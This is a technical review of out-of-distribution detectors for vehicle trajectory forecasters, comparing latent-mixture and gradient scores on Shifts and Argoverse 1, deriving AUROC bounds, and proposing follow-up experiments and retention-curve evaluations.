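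The mixture's second result, 59.3%, comes from a version of HiVT* in which the variance is fixed at one instead of predicted. Wiederer and colleagues fixed it to match the competition's accuracy measure, then retrained the network and refitted the mixture. The mixture uses only the encoder's features, so the fixed variance can affect it only by changing what the encoder learns. A different random start may also have affected the result, since they report only one figure for each version. Either way, retraining the forecaster changed the AUROC by 2.5 points, which is more than the mixture's lead over the older scores.

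### The gradient score and its ablation

De Vita and colleagues added a second decoder, which forecasts part of the past track, to the trained network from Wiederer and colleagues. The mixture's 56.8% and the gradient score's 71.0% therefore presumably come from the same encoder. The gradient score is 14.2 points higher, and 11.7 points above the mixture's best result of 59.3%.

Part of this lead could come from scoring whole scenes instead of single road users. This problem is less likely to affect De Vita and colleagues' ablation study, which changes one part of the method at a time, because the same group ran every variant. They compared their decoder with an autoencoder, which reconstructs the whole observed track, and a masked autoencoder, which fills in a randomly hidden half of it. For each model, they tested the loss and the length of its gradient at three places in the network as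 detection scores.

| Model | Loss | Gradient, all parameters | Gradient, latent features | Gradient, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 50.0% | 57.3% | 56.3% | 50.6% |
| Masked autoencoder | 49.0% | 57.5% | 56.1% | 50.5% |
| Forecasting the past | 51.0% | 58.7% | 60.2% | 71.3% |

For all three models, the loss detects out-of-distribution data at close to chance level. For the forecasting decoder, the last-layer gradient does 20 points better than the loss, even though both are computed from the same prediction of the same motion. Scoring whole scenes can't explain that gap if both methods score the same unit, whether that is a scene or a single prediction.

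De Vita and colleagues write that their method beats the autoencoders by over 20 points, which is true for gradients at the last layer. The autoencoders do better with gradients over all parameters, and the method beats the best of those results by 13.8 points.

The comparison with the autoencoders also changes two things at once. The autoencoders minimise squared error, while the forecasting decoder predicts a distribution with its own spread. For an autoencoder whose last layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, the gradient with respect to that input is

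∇L = 2Wᵀ(x̂ − x)

where x is the true track and x̂ the reconstruction. W is the same for every scene, so the length of this gradient ranks scenes much as the loss does. This fits the results of 50.6% and 50.0%. The forecasting decoder's gradient also depends on the predicted spread, so its advantage could come from forecasting, from predicting a spread, or from both. An autoencoder that predicts a spread, and a forecasting decoder trained on squared error, would separate these possibilities.

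The choice of layer matters too, since the last layer is 11 points better than the next-best choice. If De Vita and colleagues chose the last layer because of these results, they used OOD labels to design the detector. The gap is too large to be sampling noise, but another layer might work better in other cities. They don't report a layer ablation for Argoverse.

The paper reports its headline result as 71.0%, 71.3% and 70.9% in different places. These small differences are consistent with its statement that results on Shifts were stable across repeated runs, but it doesn't report the number of runs or how much their results varied.

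### Results on Argoverse 1

On Argoverse 1, De Vita and colleagues compared the gradient score with three one-class methods on each of their manoeuvre hold-outs.

| Removed from training | KDE | OC-SVM | Isolation forest | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right turns | 56.1% | 56.4% | 61.0% | 71.3% |
| Left turns | 55.2% | 52.8% | 53.2% | 70.3% |
| High speed | 70.8% | 61.6% | 65.4% | 79.2% |

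The gradient score beats the best baseline by 10.3 points on right turns, 15.1 on left turns and 8.4 on speed. All four detectors do best on the speed split. KDE rises by about 15 points from turns to speed, although the dataset and encoder design stay the same, so no single AUROC describes how hard shift detection is on Argoverse. The table lacks a speed-only baseline, so readers can't tell how much of the 79.2% comes from speed alone.

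De Vita and colleagues report that results varied noticeably more between runs on Argoverse than on Shifts, and they call the Argoverse estimates less reliable. They attribute this to unstable training after so many tracks were removed. They explain the small difference between left and right turns by the larger number of right turns in the data. But this one-point difference could just as well be due to chance, since the runs were unstable and the spread was not published.

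A more serious problem is that OOD inputs have larger gradients on Shifts but often have smaller ones on Argoverse. If most OOD inputs on Argoverse had smaller gradients, treating large gradients as OOD would give an AUROC below 50%, yet all three published results are above 70%. De Vita and colleagues may have reversed the score for some splits, or the smaller gradients may come from other runs. They don't say which, so it's worth checking the released code before using the method.

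### What can be compared

The gradient score reached 71.0% on Shifts and 71.3% on right turns in Argoverse, but the two figures come from very different tests.

| | Shifts | Argoverse 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of OOD | New city, sometimes with rain or snow | Movement removed from training |
| Forecaster's training data | All dry Moscow training scenes | What remains after the removal |
| Observed motion | 5 s | 2 s |
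| Motion the second decoder predicts | About 2.5 s | 1 s |
| Other detectors tested | Path confidence, SNGP, error network, latent mixture | KDE, OC-SVM, isolation forest |
| Variation between runs | Low | Higher |

Detectors that behave differently can also have the same AUROC. Suppose one detector separates 42% of OOD inputs perfectly from in-distribution inputs and scores the rest at chance level. Its AUROC is 0.42 × 100% + 0.58 × 50% = 71%. Another detector also reaches 71% by scoring all OOD inputs slightly higher, on average, than in-distribution inputs. At a threshold that allows 5% false alarms, the first detects 45% of OOD inputs and the second only 19%, under the bell-curve assumption used earlier. The first kind of detector is plausible on Argoverse if some turns are already visible in the observed track and others begin later.

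A detector's lead over other detectors on the same split is more informative than its AUROC alone. In De Vita and colleagues' driving simulator tests, for example, the gradient score reached an AUROC of 99.9% one second before a crash in merging traffic, but so did a plain autoencoder, so the crashes must have been easy to recognise. At intersections, the gradient score reached 96.1%, while the best baseline reached only 67.9%.

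By this standard, the evidence favours the gradient score on both datasets. It came first in all four tests, by at least eight points. However, the group that designed the score also ran all four tests. The baselines also differ between the datasets, so the sizes of the leads can't be compared across them.

These results also don't show how the latent mixture would perform on Argoverse. The most similar method tested there is KDE, which also estimates the density of latent features. KDE scored 55 to 56% on turns, similar to the mixture's 56.8% on Shifts, but a much higher 70.8% on speed. The mixture might follow the same pattern on Argoverse, or it might do better than KDE on every split.

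This difficulty extends beyond these two datasets. Navarro and colleagues point out that methods for handling shift in forecasting are hard to compare because each uses its own choice of shift. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* adds that many researchers treat another dataset as OOD.

### A crossed experiment

A fair comparison would run every detector on every split, with one encoder design throughout. It would also create the same kinds of shift in both datasets. Otherwise, the effect of the dataset and the effect of the shift remain mixed together, as they are now. Three kinds of shift are possible in both Shifts and Argoverse 1:

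| Shift | Shifts | Argoverse 1 |
|---|---|---|
| New city | Train on dry Moscow, test on dry Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor | Train on Pittsburgh, test on Miami |
| Left turns | Remove them from dry Moscow | Remove them from both cities |
| High speed | Remove fast vehicles from dry Moscow | Remove fast vehicles from both cities |

The experiment could proceed as follows:

1. Give both datasets the same input: two seconds of positions at five per second, one target vehicle per scene, and only the map elements that both provide.
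2. Use the same rules for turns and speed in both, and the same number of vehicles in all six training sets.
3. Train five HiVT networks on each training set from different random starts, or 30 networks in all.
4. Fit every detector to every network: the latent mixture, KDE, OC-SVM, isolation forest, SNGP, error network and gradient score. The five networks for each training set also provide the ensemble baseline.
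5. Fix all settings and the direction of each score without OOD data.
6. Report the AUROC for each combination of detector and split, with its variation over the five networks.

Training five networks is worthwhile because the two versions of HiVT* differed by 2.5 points with the same detector. Without repeated training, a researcher couldn't tell such a difference from a real advantage.

To interpret the results, the researcher would compare one detector's lead over another across the six splits. If, for example, the gradient score led the mixture by 12 points on turns and 2 points on new cities in both datasets, the lead would depend on the kind of shift. If it instead led by 12 points on every Shifts split and 2 points on every Argoverse split, the difference would come from the datasets, for example from their tracks or their choice of scenes.

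The experiment also needs a simple baseline on each split. Navarro and colleagues compare each forecaster with a naive one and warn that a very weak baseline makes the differences between models less informative. The vehicle's speed and the number of nearby vehicles would be suitable baselines for detection.

Navarro and colleagues ranked forecasters by accuracy relative to the naive model and by stability under shift, and the two rankings were almost opposite. An average over all six splits would hide much of the result. Publishing every combination lets an engineer look up the shift that matters for a particular fleet.

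Cutting the Shifts history from five seconds to two may lower the detectors' scores, so the researcher should also run the tests with the full five seconds to measure how much each detector gains from the longer history.

A much smaller version would fill only the gaps in the published results, by running the latent mixture on the three Argoverse splits, and KDE, OC-SVM and isolation forest on the official Shifts split. These six tests need no new forecasting networks if the researcher can obtain the trained ones. For KDE and OC-SVM, a random sample of 200,000 Shifts feature vectors would keep the computation manageable and roughly match the size of the full Argoverse training set. The results would show whether the mixture also beats the one-class methods on Argoverse, but not whether the dataset or the kind of shift causes any difference.

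## Finding out why a detector behaves differently

On Shifts, the latent mixture reached an AUROC of 56.8% and the gradient score reached 71.0%, although both presumably use the same encoder. The gradient score also passed 70% on Argoverse, but OOD inputs there often had smaller gradients rather than larger ones. Nearly every explanation for the measured scores and scene counts is still an inference, but the explanations predict different results in follow-up tests, many of which need no new forecasting model.

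### How much the inputs differ

No detector can separate ID from OOD inputs if the two hardly differ. Total variation distance (TV) measures this difference as the largest gap between the share of OOD inputs and the share of ID inputs that fit the same description. If 40% of OOD scenes contain a roundabout but only 15% of ID scenes do, TV is at least 0.25. TV is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap.

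"Scores above the threshold" is also a description, so the detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate f by at most TV:

detection rate ≤ min(f + TV, 1)

The AUROC is the area under the curve of detection rate against f. The limit on the right rises from TV to 1 as f goes from 0 to 1 − TV, and then stays at 1. Therefore

AUROC ≤ (1 − TV)(1 + TV)/2 + TV = ½ + TV − TV²/2

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, apply the same bound to detectors of machine-written text. Solving it for TV gives the smallest difference between inputs that could have produced a published score:

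TV ≥ 1 − √(2 · (1 − AUROC))

| Result | AUROC | Smallest possible TV |
|---|---|---|
| Latent mixture, Shifts | 56.8% | 0.07 |
| Gradient score, Shifts | 71.0% | 0.24 |
| Gradient score, Argoverse right turns | 71.3% | 0.24 |
| Gradient score, Argoverse high speed | 79.2% | 0.36 |

The true distance is probably larger, because an AUROC can reach the bound only if every kind of input is either equally common in both groups or absent from one of them. If the scores follow two bell curves with the same spread, an AUROC of 71% corresponds to a TV of about 0.30. Chakraborty and colleagues write that a detector based on the likelihood ratio attains the bound for any pair of distributions, but this holds only for the gap at one threshold. For the two bell curves, the bound allows an AUROC of 76%, but no detector that receives only these scores can exceed 71%.

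A low AUROC, by contrast, sets no upper limit on TV. A detector that gives every input the same score has an AUROC of 50% even when the two sets of inputs don't overlap. In the ablation by De Vita and colleagues, the second decoder's loss reached an AUROC of 51.0% and its last-layer gradient reached 71.3% on the same scenes, so the poor result for the loss can't mean that the scenes are alike.

The same argument applies to the mixture's 56.8% if both detectors scored the same unit. If the gradient score's 71% is for whole scenes, then 0.24 is the minimum TV distance between scenes, and single vehicles may differ less. Chakraborty and colleagues show that pooling makes sources easier to tell apart. With a TV distance of 0.1, the best possible AUROC is about 60% for one text, but it approaches 100% as the detector receives more independent texts from the same source.

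A tester can estimate how much the inputs differ by training a classifier on labelled examples from both groups. Shifts has enough data for this, because the official split leaves thousands of training scenes from Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv unused. The classifier learns to distinguish these scenes from dry Moscow scenes, and the tester measures its AUROC on the evaluation set. The result shows how much a detector could have found, although the classifier isn't an OOD detector itself because it learns from OOD data. A second classifier that receives only the 128 latent features shows how much of the difference the encoder preserves.

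| Classifier on tracks and map | Classifier on latent features | Likely reason for a detector's low score |
|---|---|---|
| Near 50% | Near 50% | The inputs may hardly differ |
| High | Near 50% | The encoder discards the difference |
| High | High | The detector's formula misses the difference |

The classifier could memorise individual streets in Ann Arbor, so the training and test scenes should come from different streets. A classifier trained without the map would show whether the traffic differs as well as the roads. Like a detector, a classifier can fail to separate datasets that differ, so it's worth trying several designs. *Estimating the Arc Length of the Optimal ROC Curve* (2021) instead estimates the length of the best possible ROC curve and derives a lower limit on the best AUROC from it. That length is √2 for identical distributions and 2 for completely separate ones.

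### Ordinary scenes with an OOD label

The Shifts label records where Yandex filmed a scene, not whether anything in it is new. Many streets in Tel Aviv presumably resemble some street in Moscow, and every vehicle inherits the label of its scene. Suppose a share f of the OOD scenes look just like Moscow scenes, and a detector separates the remaining OOD scenes from Moscow with an AUROC of a. The overall result is

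AUROC = (1 − f) · a + f · 50%

A detector that is excellent at spotting unfamiliar scenes (a = 95%) would have an overall AUROC of only 71% if just over half of the OOD scenes looked ordinary (f = 53%). The table shows other combinations of a and f that give the same AUROC.

| AUROC on the unusual OOD scenes | Ordinary share if the total is 71% | Ordinary share if the total is 56.8% |
|---|---|---|
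| 100% | 58% | 86% |
| 95% | 53% | 85% |
| 80% | 30% | 77% |

A single AUROC can't determine both the share of OOD scenes that are ordinary and how well the detector separates the rest, but the detection rate at 5% false alarms can help. Under the bell-curve assumption, that rate is 38% if 53% of the OOD scenes are ordinary and the detector separates the rest with an AUROC of 95%, compared with the 19% calculated earlier for a detector that raises every OOD score by a similar amount. De Vita and colleagues report only the AUROC, so measuring the detection rate requires running their code.

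A more direct test matches each OOD scene to the Moscow scene with the closest speeds, number of vehicles, lane layout and junction type. The tester then sorts the OOD scenes by how close their match is and computes the AUROC for each quarter. If the AUROC rises from about 50% in the closest quarter to 90% in the most distant one, scenes that are labelled OOD but resemble Moscow scenes explain most of the low overall score. If it stays near 71% in every quarter, the detector is reacting to something that nearly all the OOD scenes share, such as a property of the map or the recording hours.

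Li and colleagues make a related criticism of feature-based detectors, arguing that they wrongly equate distance in feature space with being OOD, which causes errors that no threshold can remove. They also report that several common remedies do not solve this problem, including larger models, more training data, better estimates of epistemic uncertainty, and training on example outliers. Their evidence comes from image classification, but the argument also applies to a Tel Aviv street whose features match those of a Moscow street.

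Late turns have a similar effect in Argoverse, so the same overall score can come from familiar-looking streets in Shifts and from late turns in Argoverse.

### City or weather

De Vita and colleagues conclude from their Shifts result that the gradient score captures both new cities and new weather. The scene counts allow a check of how much weather alone could contribute. At most 21% of the OOD evaluation scenes have rain, sleet or snow. A detector that recognised every one of them perfectly, and nothing else, would score

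0.207 × 100% + 0.793 × 50% ≈ 60%

At the more likely wet share of 11%, a detector that recognised only wet scenes would score about 55%. An AUROC of 71% per scene must therefore reflect differences between the cities. Even if the gradient score recognised every wet scene, it would need an AUROC of at least 63% on the dry ones to reach 71% overall.

The limit is less strict if the published figure counts vehicles, because wet scenes could contain more of them. But for precipitation alone to produce 71%, the wet OOD scenes would need nearly three times as many vehicles per scene as the dry ones, which is hard to believe. The mixture's 56.8% is below the 60% limit, so that detector could be responding only to precipitation and not to the cities. This is unlikely because rain changes the tracks so little, but the overall score doesn't rule it out.

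The city-only and weather-only tests described earlier would separate the two causes. If the gradient score stays near 71% in the city-only test and falls to 50% in the weather-only test, it detects changes in city but not in weather.

### When unfamiliar inputs look too normal

The latent mixture assumes that unfamiliar inputs lie where training data are rare. Research on images has found exceptions. Generative models that learn the probability density of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, give higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. *OOD Detection with immature Models* reports that the effect is strongest when the training images are more complex than the OOD images. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* reports that the house numbers get higher densities whatever the model was trained on,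 and that the density closely tracks how much a simple program can compress an image.

Researchers disagree about the cause. According to *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024), the density can be very high in a region so small that it holds almost no probability, which is why these models never generate house numbers. Its detector accepts an input only if the density is high and the surrounding region is large enough to hold more than a negligible amount of probability. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes two other views. Some researchers blame errors in the estimated density, and others think the density mostly reflects simple visual details shared by many datasets.

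An empty, straight street in Ann Arbor could cause the same error as a house-number image. In the earlier example of one bell curve with 128 independent features, half the squared distance from the centre averages 64 for ID inputs, with a standard deviation of 8. If every feature of the street lies half as far from the centre as usual, the street's value is 16, which is six standard deviations below the average. Hardly any Moscow scene has a value that low, yet the detector ranks the street as the most normal scene in the test.

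A typicality score avoids this mistake by measuring the distance from the average score in either direction:

typicality score = |log q(h) − average log q(h) on held-out ID data|

The quiet street now gets one of the highest OOD scores. A tester can compute this score from the mixture's existing outputs without retraining. If the AUROC rises well above 56.8%, many OOD scenes were too simple for the original score to detect. Malinin and colleagues also suggest comparing the distributions of log-likelihood scores on ID and OOD data to design a better detection score for Shifts.

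Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, found that density scores perform about as well as the best other methods when a strong density model works on the features of a pre-trained encoder instead of on raw images. The mixture for Shifts also works on features, so its weakness may come from its six bell curves or from the encoder, which learned only to forecast traffic in Moscow. Fitting a more flexible density model to the same features would help separate these causes. If the AUROC hardly changes, the encoder's features are more likely to be the problem.

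Scores based on a forecast's spread can fail for a simpler reason. Guo and Su describe many shifts in forecasting as silent, because the predicted paths look plausible and the reported uncertainty doesn't rise even though the forecasts are wrong. This would fit the 50.3% score for predicted spread on Shifts.

The distance between the OOD data and the training data also matters. Researchers call OOD data "near" when they closely resemble the training data and "far" when they clearly differ. Cars on dry streets in another city are probably near OOD for a model trained in Moscow, but many detectors were tested on images that are far OOD. This is another reason results on images may not carry over to Shifts.

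A detector's performance often differs greatly between test sets, even with a fixed model. Huang and colleagues tested a detector based on feature distance on one image classifier. Its AUROC was 72.1% on pictures of textures, about 65% on two sets of scenes, and 46.3% on photographs from the nature site iNaturalist. The last result is below chance, so the unfamiliar photographs lay slightly closer to the training data than the familiar ones. Igoe and colleagues tested gradient scores on six pairs of image datasets, and each score's AUROC had a standard deviation of 3 to 15 points across the pairs. A ten-point difference between Shifts and Argoverse would not be surprising even if both used the same kind of shift.

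### Parked and moving vehicles

A detector can also separate cities by how many cars are parked, without any parked car being unusual. Suppose a score has only two values, high for stationary vehicles and low for moving ones. If p is the share of stationary vehicles in each group, counting ties as half gives

AUROC = ½ + (p_OOD − p_ID)/2

Malinin and colleagues don't report these shares by city, but the method used earlier for night scenes gives a rough estimate. The evaluation portion has a smaller share of its scenes from Moscow than the training portion does. It averages 18.2 vehicles per scene, 8.7 of them stationary, compared with 20.6 and 9.2 in the training portion. If each place has the same traffic in both portions, Moscow has about 21 vehicles per scene, 44% of them stationary, and the other five cities have about 13, 57% of them stationary.

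With these shares, a score that ranks stationary vehicles highest has an AUROC of about 56%, and one that ranks them lowest has about 44%. The estimate assumes that the tags for left, right, forward, backward and stationary don't overlap, and it includes vehicles without a complete future path. It also covers five cities instead of the two in the official test, and the same method exaggerated the differences in precipitation. The real effect could be several points smaller.

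More parked cars in the OOD cities could lower the mixture's AUROC and raise the gradient score's. As explained earlier, the mixture probably gives parked cars low OOD scores, while the gradient score tends to give them high ones. By the estimate above, this could create a gap of up to 13 points, close to the published gap of 14.2. The match may be a coincidence, and parked cars alone can't produce an AUROC of 71%, because the shares of parked cars would have to differ by 42 percentage points.

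A tester can report results for stationary and moving vehicles separately, and can also compute a combined AUROC after weighting the OOD vehicles so that the share of stationary ones matches Moscow's. If weighting lowers the gradient score's AUROC from 71% to 65%, six points came from the mix of vehicles. For a detector that scores whole scenes, the tester can compare scenes with similar numbers of parked and moving cars.

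### Reversed gradients on Argoverse

De Vita and colleagues suspect that both the smaller OOD gradients and the larger variation between runs on Argoverse come from training that failed to converge. They write that removing so many tracks left a high loss at the end of training.

Research on this type of loss makes poor convergence plausible. Seitzer and colleagues trained a network to fit a simple sine wave with the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, and the fit was still poor after ten million updates. With squared error, the same task took about 100,000 updates. The cause is the problem described earlier, in which the network predicts a wide spread for hard examples, which then have little influence on training.

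But poor convergence alone doesn't explain why the removed manoeuvres have smaller gradients. If the decoder fits even the remaining tracks badly, its errors on both groups should be large and the gradients noisy. That would explain the variation between runs and perhaps an AUROC near 50%, but not a consistent reversal. Incomplete training also doesn't always harm detection. *OOD Detection with immature Models* found in its image experiments that partly trained models mostly did better than fully trained ones, especially on far OOD data.

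Wide predicted spreads could also explain the difference, at least for the high-speed split. In *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty*, Zhang and Alanwar (2026) trained a forecaster on nuScenes that outputs separate terms for random noise and for the choice between possible futures. For fast vehicles, the noise term was about 94 times as large as for stationary ones, and the other term about 370 times as large. Their training data included fast vehicles, so this is only indirect evidence about a model trained without them. Still, a decoder trained on slow traffic may well have learned that its errors grow with speed, and extend that pattern to cars faster than any in its training data.

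Wide predicted spreads would shrink the gradients of these fast cars. If a slow ID car has an accurate spread σ, its average gradient is 0.8/σ. If the predicted spread for a fast car is three times as wide, its error would have to be 2.4 times its own spread to reach the same gradient. A fast car with an error of twice its spread would therefore get a lower OOD score than the average slow ID car, even though an error that large would be a clear sign of unfamiliar motion.

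The decoder also outputs the spread itself, which adds another part to the gradient. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) derives it for a variance v and an error e:

∂L/∂v = (v − e²) / (2v²)

This part also shrinks as v grows. Many networks output the logarithm of the variance instead, and then the corresponding gradient is

∂L/∂(log v) = (1 − e²/v) / 2

which depends only on the size of the error relative to the spread. A fast and a slow car that are both wrong by two standard deviations then have the same value, −1.5. Whether the decoder outputs v or log v could therefore affect the direction of the whole score, so a tester should check this in the code.

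The same mechanism could explain the opposite directions on the two datasets. If the gradient score mainly ranks vehicles by how predictable their motion is, it will be higher in cities with more parked cars, as seems to be the case on Shifts, and lower for fast cars, as in the Argoverse speed split. The turn splits are harder to judge because the removal rule is unclear. If only clear right turns are OOD, most ID cars drive straight and should have narrower spreads and larger gradients. If the training data contain only clear left turns, as the printed rule implies, the OOD group includes all the straight driving and the order could differ.

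#### How a reversed score can exceed 70%

A simple bound shows which of the published Argoverse results are compatible with smaller OOD gradients if larger gradients count as OOD. Suppose that at least half of the OOD inputs have gradients below the ID median. Each of those exceeds at most half of the ID inputs, and the others exceed at most all of them, so

AUROC ≤ 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 100% = 75%

The 79.2% on the speed split is therefore impossible under these conditions. The 71.3% on right turns is possible in theory, but only if the upper half of the OOD inputs exceeds 93% of ID inputs on average.

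Either earlier explanation, a reversed score or gradients from other runs, would resolve the conflict. The plotted gradients could also come from another split, since the caption of the Argoverse plot doesn't include the split. Or perhaps only the average gradient is lower for OOD inputs. A few nearly stationary ID cars with very large gradients can raise the ID average even if most OOD inputs have larger gradients than most ID inputs.

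De Vita and colleagues write that they configured the baselines in their driving simulator so that higher scores indicate a collision, "resolving prior inverted AUROC results". The remark doesn't cover the gradient score or Argoverse, but it makes a reversed score more plausible because it shows that score direction had caused problems elsewhere in the same study.

#### Separating the explanations

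Publishing the AUROC of every run, calculated with one fixed direction, would settle which way the gradients point. To distinguish poor convergence from wide spreads, a tester can then train a control model on a random sample of Argoverse scenes that is the same size as the reduced training set but includes all manoeuvres.

| Result | More likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The control also has a high final loss and unstable results | Too little data or poor training settings |
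| The control trains well, but fast cars still have smaller gradients | Wide spreads for fast cars, whether or not they are new |
| The control trains well and the reversal disappears | The missing manoeuvre changes the model |

Another test is to train the decoder with a different loss. Seitzer and colleagues multiply each example's loss by a power of its predicted variance, which restores some of the influence of poorly fitted examples. They found that weighting by the standard deviation usually gave the best balance between accurate predictions and accurate spreads. If a decoder trained this way fits the remaining tracks well and still gives OOD inputs smaller gradients, poor convergence is not the cause. The tester should compute the OOD score with the original loss for both decoders, because the new weighting also changes the size of the gradients.

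### History, sampling and choice of vehicle

Even with identical traffic and the same kind of shift, a detector would have different evidence on the two datasets, because the gradient score covers about 2.5 seconds of motion on Shifts and one second on Argoverse 1. If a driver brakes 1 m/s² harder than expected, the car ends up 3.1 metres behind its predicted position after 2.5 seconds, but only 0.5 metres behind after one second. The predicted spread also grows with time, so the advantage of the longer period is less than sixfold, but slow changes in behaviour should still be easier to detect on Shifts.

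Interpolation adds a smaller difference between the datasets. The method interpolates the ten positions it has to predict on Argoverse to 30, and the 13 on Shifts to 25, so about two thirds of the target points on Argoverse are interpolated, compared with about half on Shifts. The loss treats every point as separate evidence, so one real error counts roughly three times on Argoverse and twice on Shifts. This affects all inputs within a dataset similarly, but it makes a threshold chosen on Shifts meaningless on Argoverse.

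The choice of vehicles probably matters more. Argo AI selected focal vehicles with interesting motion, while Shifts includes many parked cars. Relying on the share of parked cars can therefore help a detector on Shifts but hardly at all on Argoverse.

A tester can measure these effects by running the detector on the full Shifts data, then with only one moving vehicle per scene, and then with the history also shortened to two seconds. The forecasting model needs retraining for the third run, because an encoder trained on five seconds of history may treat the missing part as unusual. A large drop in performance at the second run would point to the choice of vehicles, while a large drop at the third would point to the length of the history. Argoverse 2 scenes also have five seconds of history, so a tester can hold out the same manoeuvre twice, once with all five seconds and once with only the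 last two. Both versions contain the same scenes and labels, so a difference larger than the variation between training runs must come from the history.

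## Whether a flagged scene is one where the forecast fails

An engineer who wants the car to slow down before bad forecasts needs to test how well a score predicts forecast errors. On Shifts, a high AUROC does not guarantee that a score will do well on this test.

Malinin and colleagues built Shifts with the understanding that a model can be accurate on some shifted inputs and inaccurate on rare inputs from its own training distribution. Whether an input is ID or OOD therefore doesn't determine whether the forecast is good. They conclude that researchers should assess robustness and uncertainty together. A model should forecast well on as many inputs as it can, and its uncertainty estimate should be high on the rest so that, for example, a human driver can take over.

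### Retention curves

A retention curve measures this handover. The tester hands the model's forecasts one by one to a hypothetical expert who knows the true future, starting with the most uncertain, and counts each replaced forecast as having no error. The curve plots the average error over all forecasts, including the replaced ones, against the share that the model keeps. A smaller area under the curve is better.

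Suppose there are four forecasts. A car at a Moscow junction turns the opposite way from its forecast (an error of 4 metres), a moving car in Tel Aviv brakes early (3 metres), a car on a straight road in Moscow speeds up a little (1 metre), and a parked car in Tel Aviv stays where it is (0 metres). The table compares two orders for handing over these forecasts. The perfect order starts with the largest error, while the other starts with both Tel Aviv cars, followed by the car on the straight road.

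| Forecasts kept | Average error, largest errors first | Average error, Tel Aviv first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 m | 2.00 m |
| 3 | 1.00 m | 1.25 m |
| 2 | 0.25 m | 1.25 m |
| 1 | 0 m | 1.00 m |
| 0 | 0 m | 0 m |

If the points are joined by straight lines, the area under the curve is 0.56 for the perfect ordering and 1.13 for handing over Tel Aviv first. A random order gives 1.00 on average, half the initial error. Handing over Tel Aviv first is therefore worse than random here, although it detects the new city with an AUROC of 100%.

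The area also depends on the forecaster, because a model with errors half as large has half the area for the same ordering. It is safer to compare each area with half of that model's average error, which is the area a random order would give. The winning entry in the Shifts Challenge, for example, had an area of 0.455 for weighted ADE, slightly worse than the 0.440 of path confidence on HiVT\*. But the winner's forecasts had larger errors, and its area is 51% below that of a random order, while path confidence on HiVT\* is only 18% below.

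These areas depend on how the code treats discarded forecasts, so the code is worth checking. Wiederer and colleagues describe averaging the error over only the remaining forecasts. Under that method, discarding forecasts in random order would leave the average flat, and the area would equal HiVT\*'s average error of 1.072 metres. They report exactly half that, 0.536, so their figures must count discarded forecasts as having zero error, as Malinin and colleagues do.

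Malinin and colleagues also use a version that treats each forecast as either good enough to accept or not. It plots the F1 score, which is high only if most accepted forecasts are good and the model accepts most of the good ones.

### Ranking errors on Shifts

Wiederer and colleagues computed both measures for five scores on the same forecaster. The last column of the table gives the share of the possible improvement that each score achieves, where a random order is 0% and a perfect order is 100%. The row for a perfect city detector is calculated from the published average errors, assuming a score that ranks every OOD request above every ID request and orders the requests within each group randomly.

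| Score on HiVT\* | AUROC | Retention area | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Gaussian mixture | 56.8% | 0.440 | 28% |
| Path confidence | 54.6% | 0.440 | 28% |
| SNGP | 52.6% | 0.265 | 78% |
| Error network | 52.3% | 0.232 | 88% |
| Spread of the forecast | 50.3% | 0.244 | 84% |
| Perfect city detector | 100% | 0.520 | 5% |
| Perfect ordering by error | Not given | 0.190 | 100% |

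The spread of the forecast is useless for detecting the shift, but it is almost the best score for ranking errors. A perfect city detector would hardly help rank errors, because the average error is only 20% higher in the new cities, while errors within each city vary enormously. So even a score with an AUROC of 100% on Shifts could be of little use for deciding which forecasts to trust. The latent mixture ranks errors better than a perfect city detector would, so it must respond to something besides the city. Parked cars are a likely reason, since they are easy to forecast and probably fall in a dense part of the feature space.

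The error network has three layers and 5,712 parameters. Wiederer and colleagues train it to predict the logarithm of each forecast's weighted ADE from the 128 latent features. The logarithm keeps a few very large errors from dominating training. A tester who reuses the method should take the target errors from held-out Moscow scenes, because a forecaster usually makes smaller errors on the scenes it was trained on.

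The published retention areas suggest that an error network trained in Moscow ranks forecasts in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor about as well as forecasts in Moscow. Its area is 57% below random on the ID requests and 56% below random on the OOD requests. Retention area depends only on the order of the predicted errors, so it would stay the same if the network predicted errors that were uniformly too small in a new city. A planner that relied on those predictions in metres would then leave too little room.

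No one has published a retention area for the gradient score, and it could be poor. The score tends to be high for nearly stationary cars, whose forecasts have small errors, so it might even rank errors worse than chance. Anyone with De Vita and colleagues' code and the Shifts evaluation set could compute the area without training another model.

### Which of the two a car needs

The error estimate is more useful than a shift detector for deciding when to slow down. A shift detector seems better suited to decisions about the fleet, such as which recordings to add to the training data or whether the cars are ready for a new city.

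Wiederer and colleagues want a car to have both an error estimate and an OOD score. They argue that a scene with a low predicted error but a high OOD score needs caution, because the scene is new to the model and the error estimate may be wrong. This is sensible in principle, but on Shifts the error network kept its ranking in the new cities, and a mixture with an AUROC of 56.8% would mostly interrupt the car in ordinary scenes. Wiederer and colleagues leave open how a planner should use the two numbers.

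### Errors that affect the car's plan

Many large forecast errors don't matter to the self-driving car. Suppose the forecaster expects a nearby car to stay in its lane. If it turns into the self-driving car's lane, the planner needs to know at once. If it turns away, the forecast is just as wrong, but the road ahead is now clearer. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, built a detector that flags only the first case:

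1. The forecaster samples M possible futures for each nearby road user.
2. The planner computes the cost of its own plan under each sample. The cost rises, for example, when another car comes close or a collision is near.
3. As time passes, the detector computes the cost that the car actually experiences.
4. It raises an alarm if this cost is higher than almost all of the M predicted ones.

With this rule, an engineer can set the threshold without any data. Suppose a failure is real when the experienced cost is in the top 5% of the predicted distribution, and the detector raises an alarm only when that cost exceeds all M sampled costs. A false alarm then requires all M samples to fall outside the top 5%, which has a probability of 0.95 to the power M. With 59 samples, this is just under 5%. The limits on false alarms and missed failures always add up to 100% in this analysis, so the limit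 on missed failures is just over 95%, which is too high to be useful.

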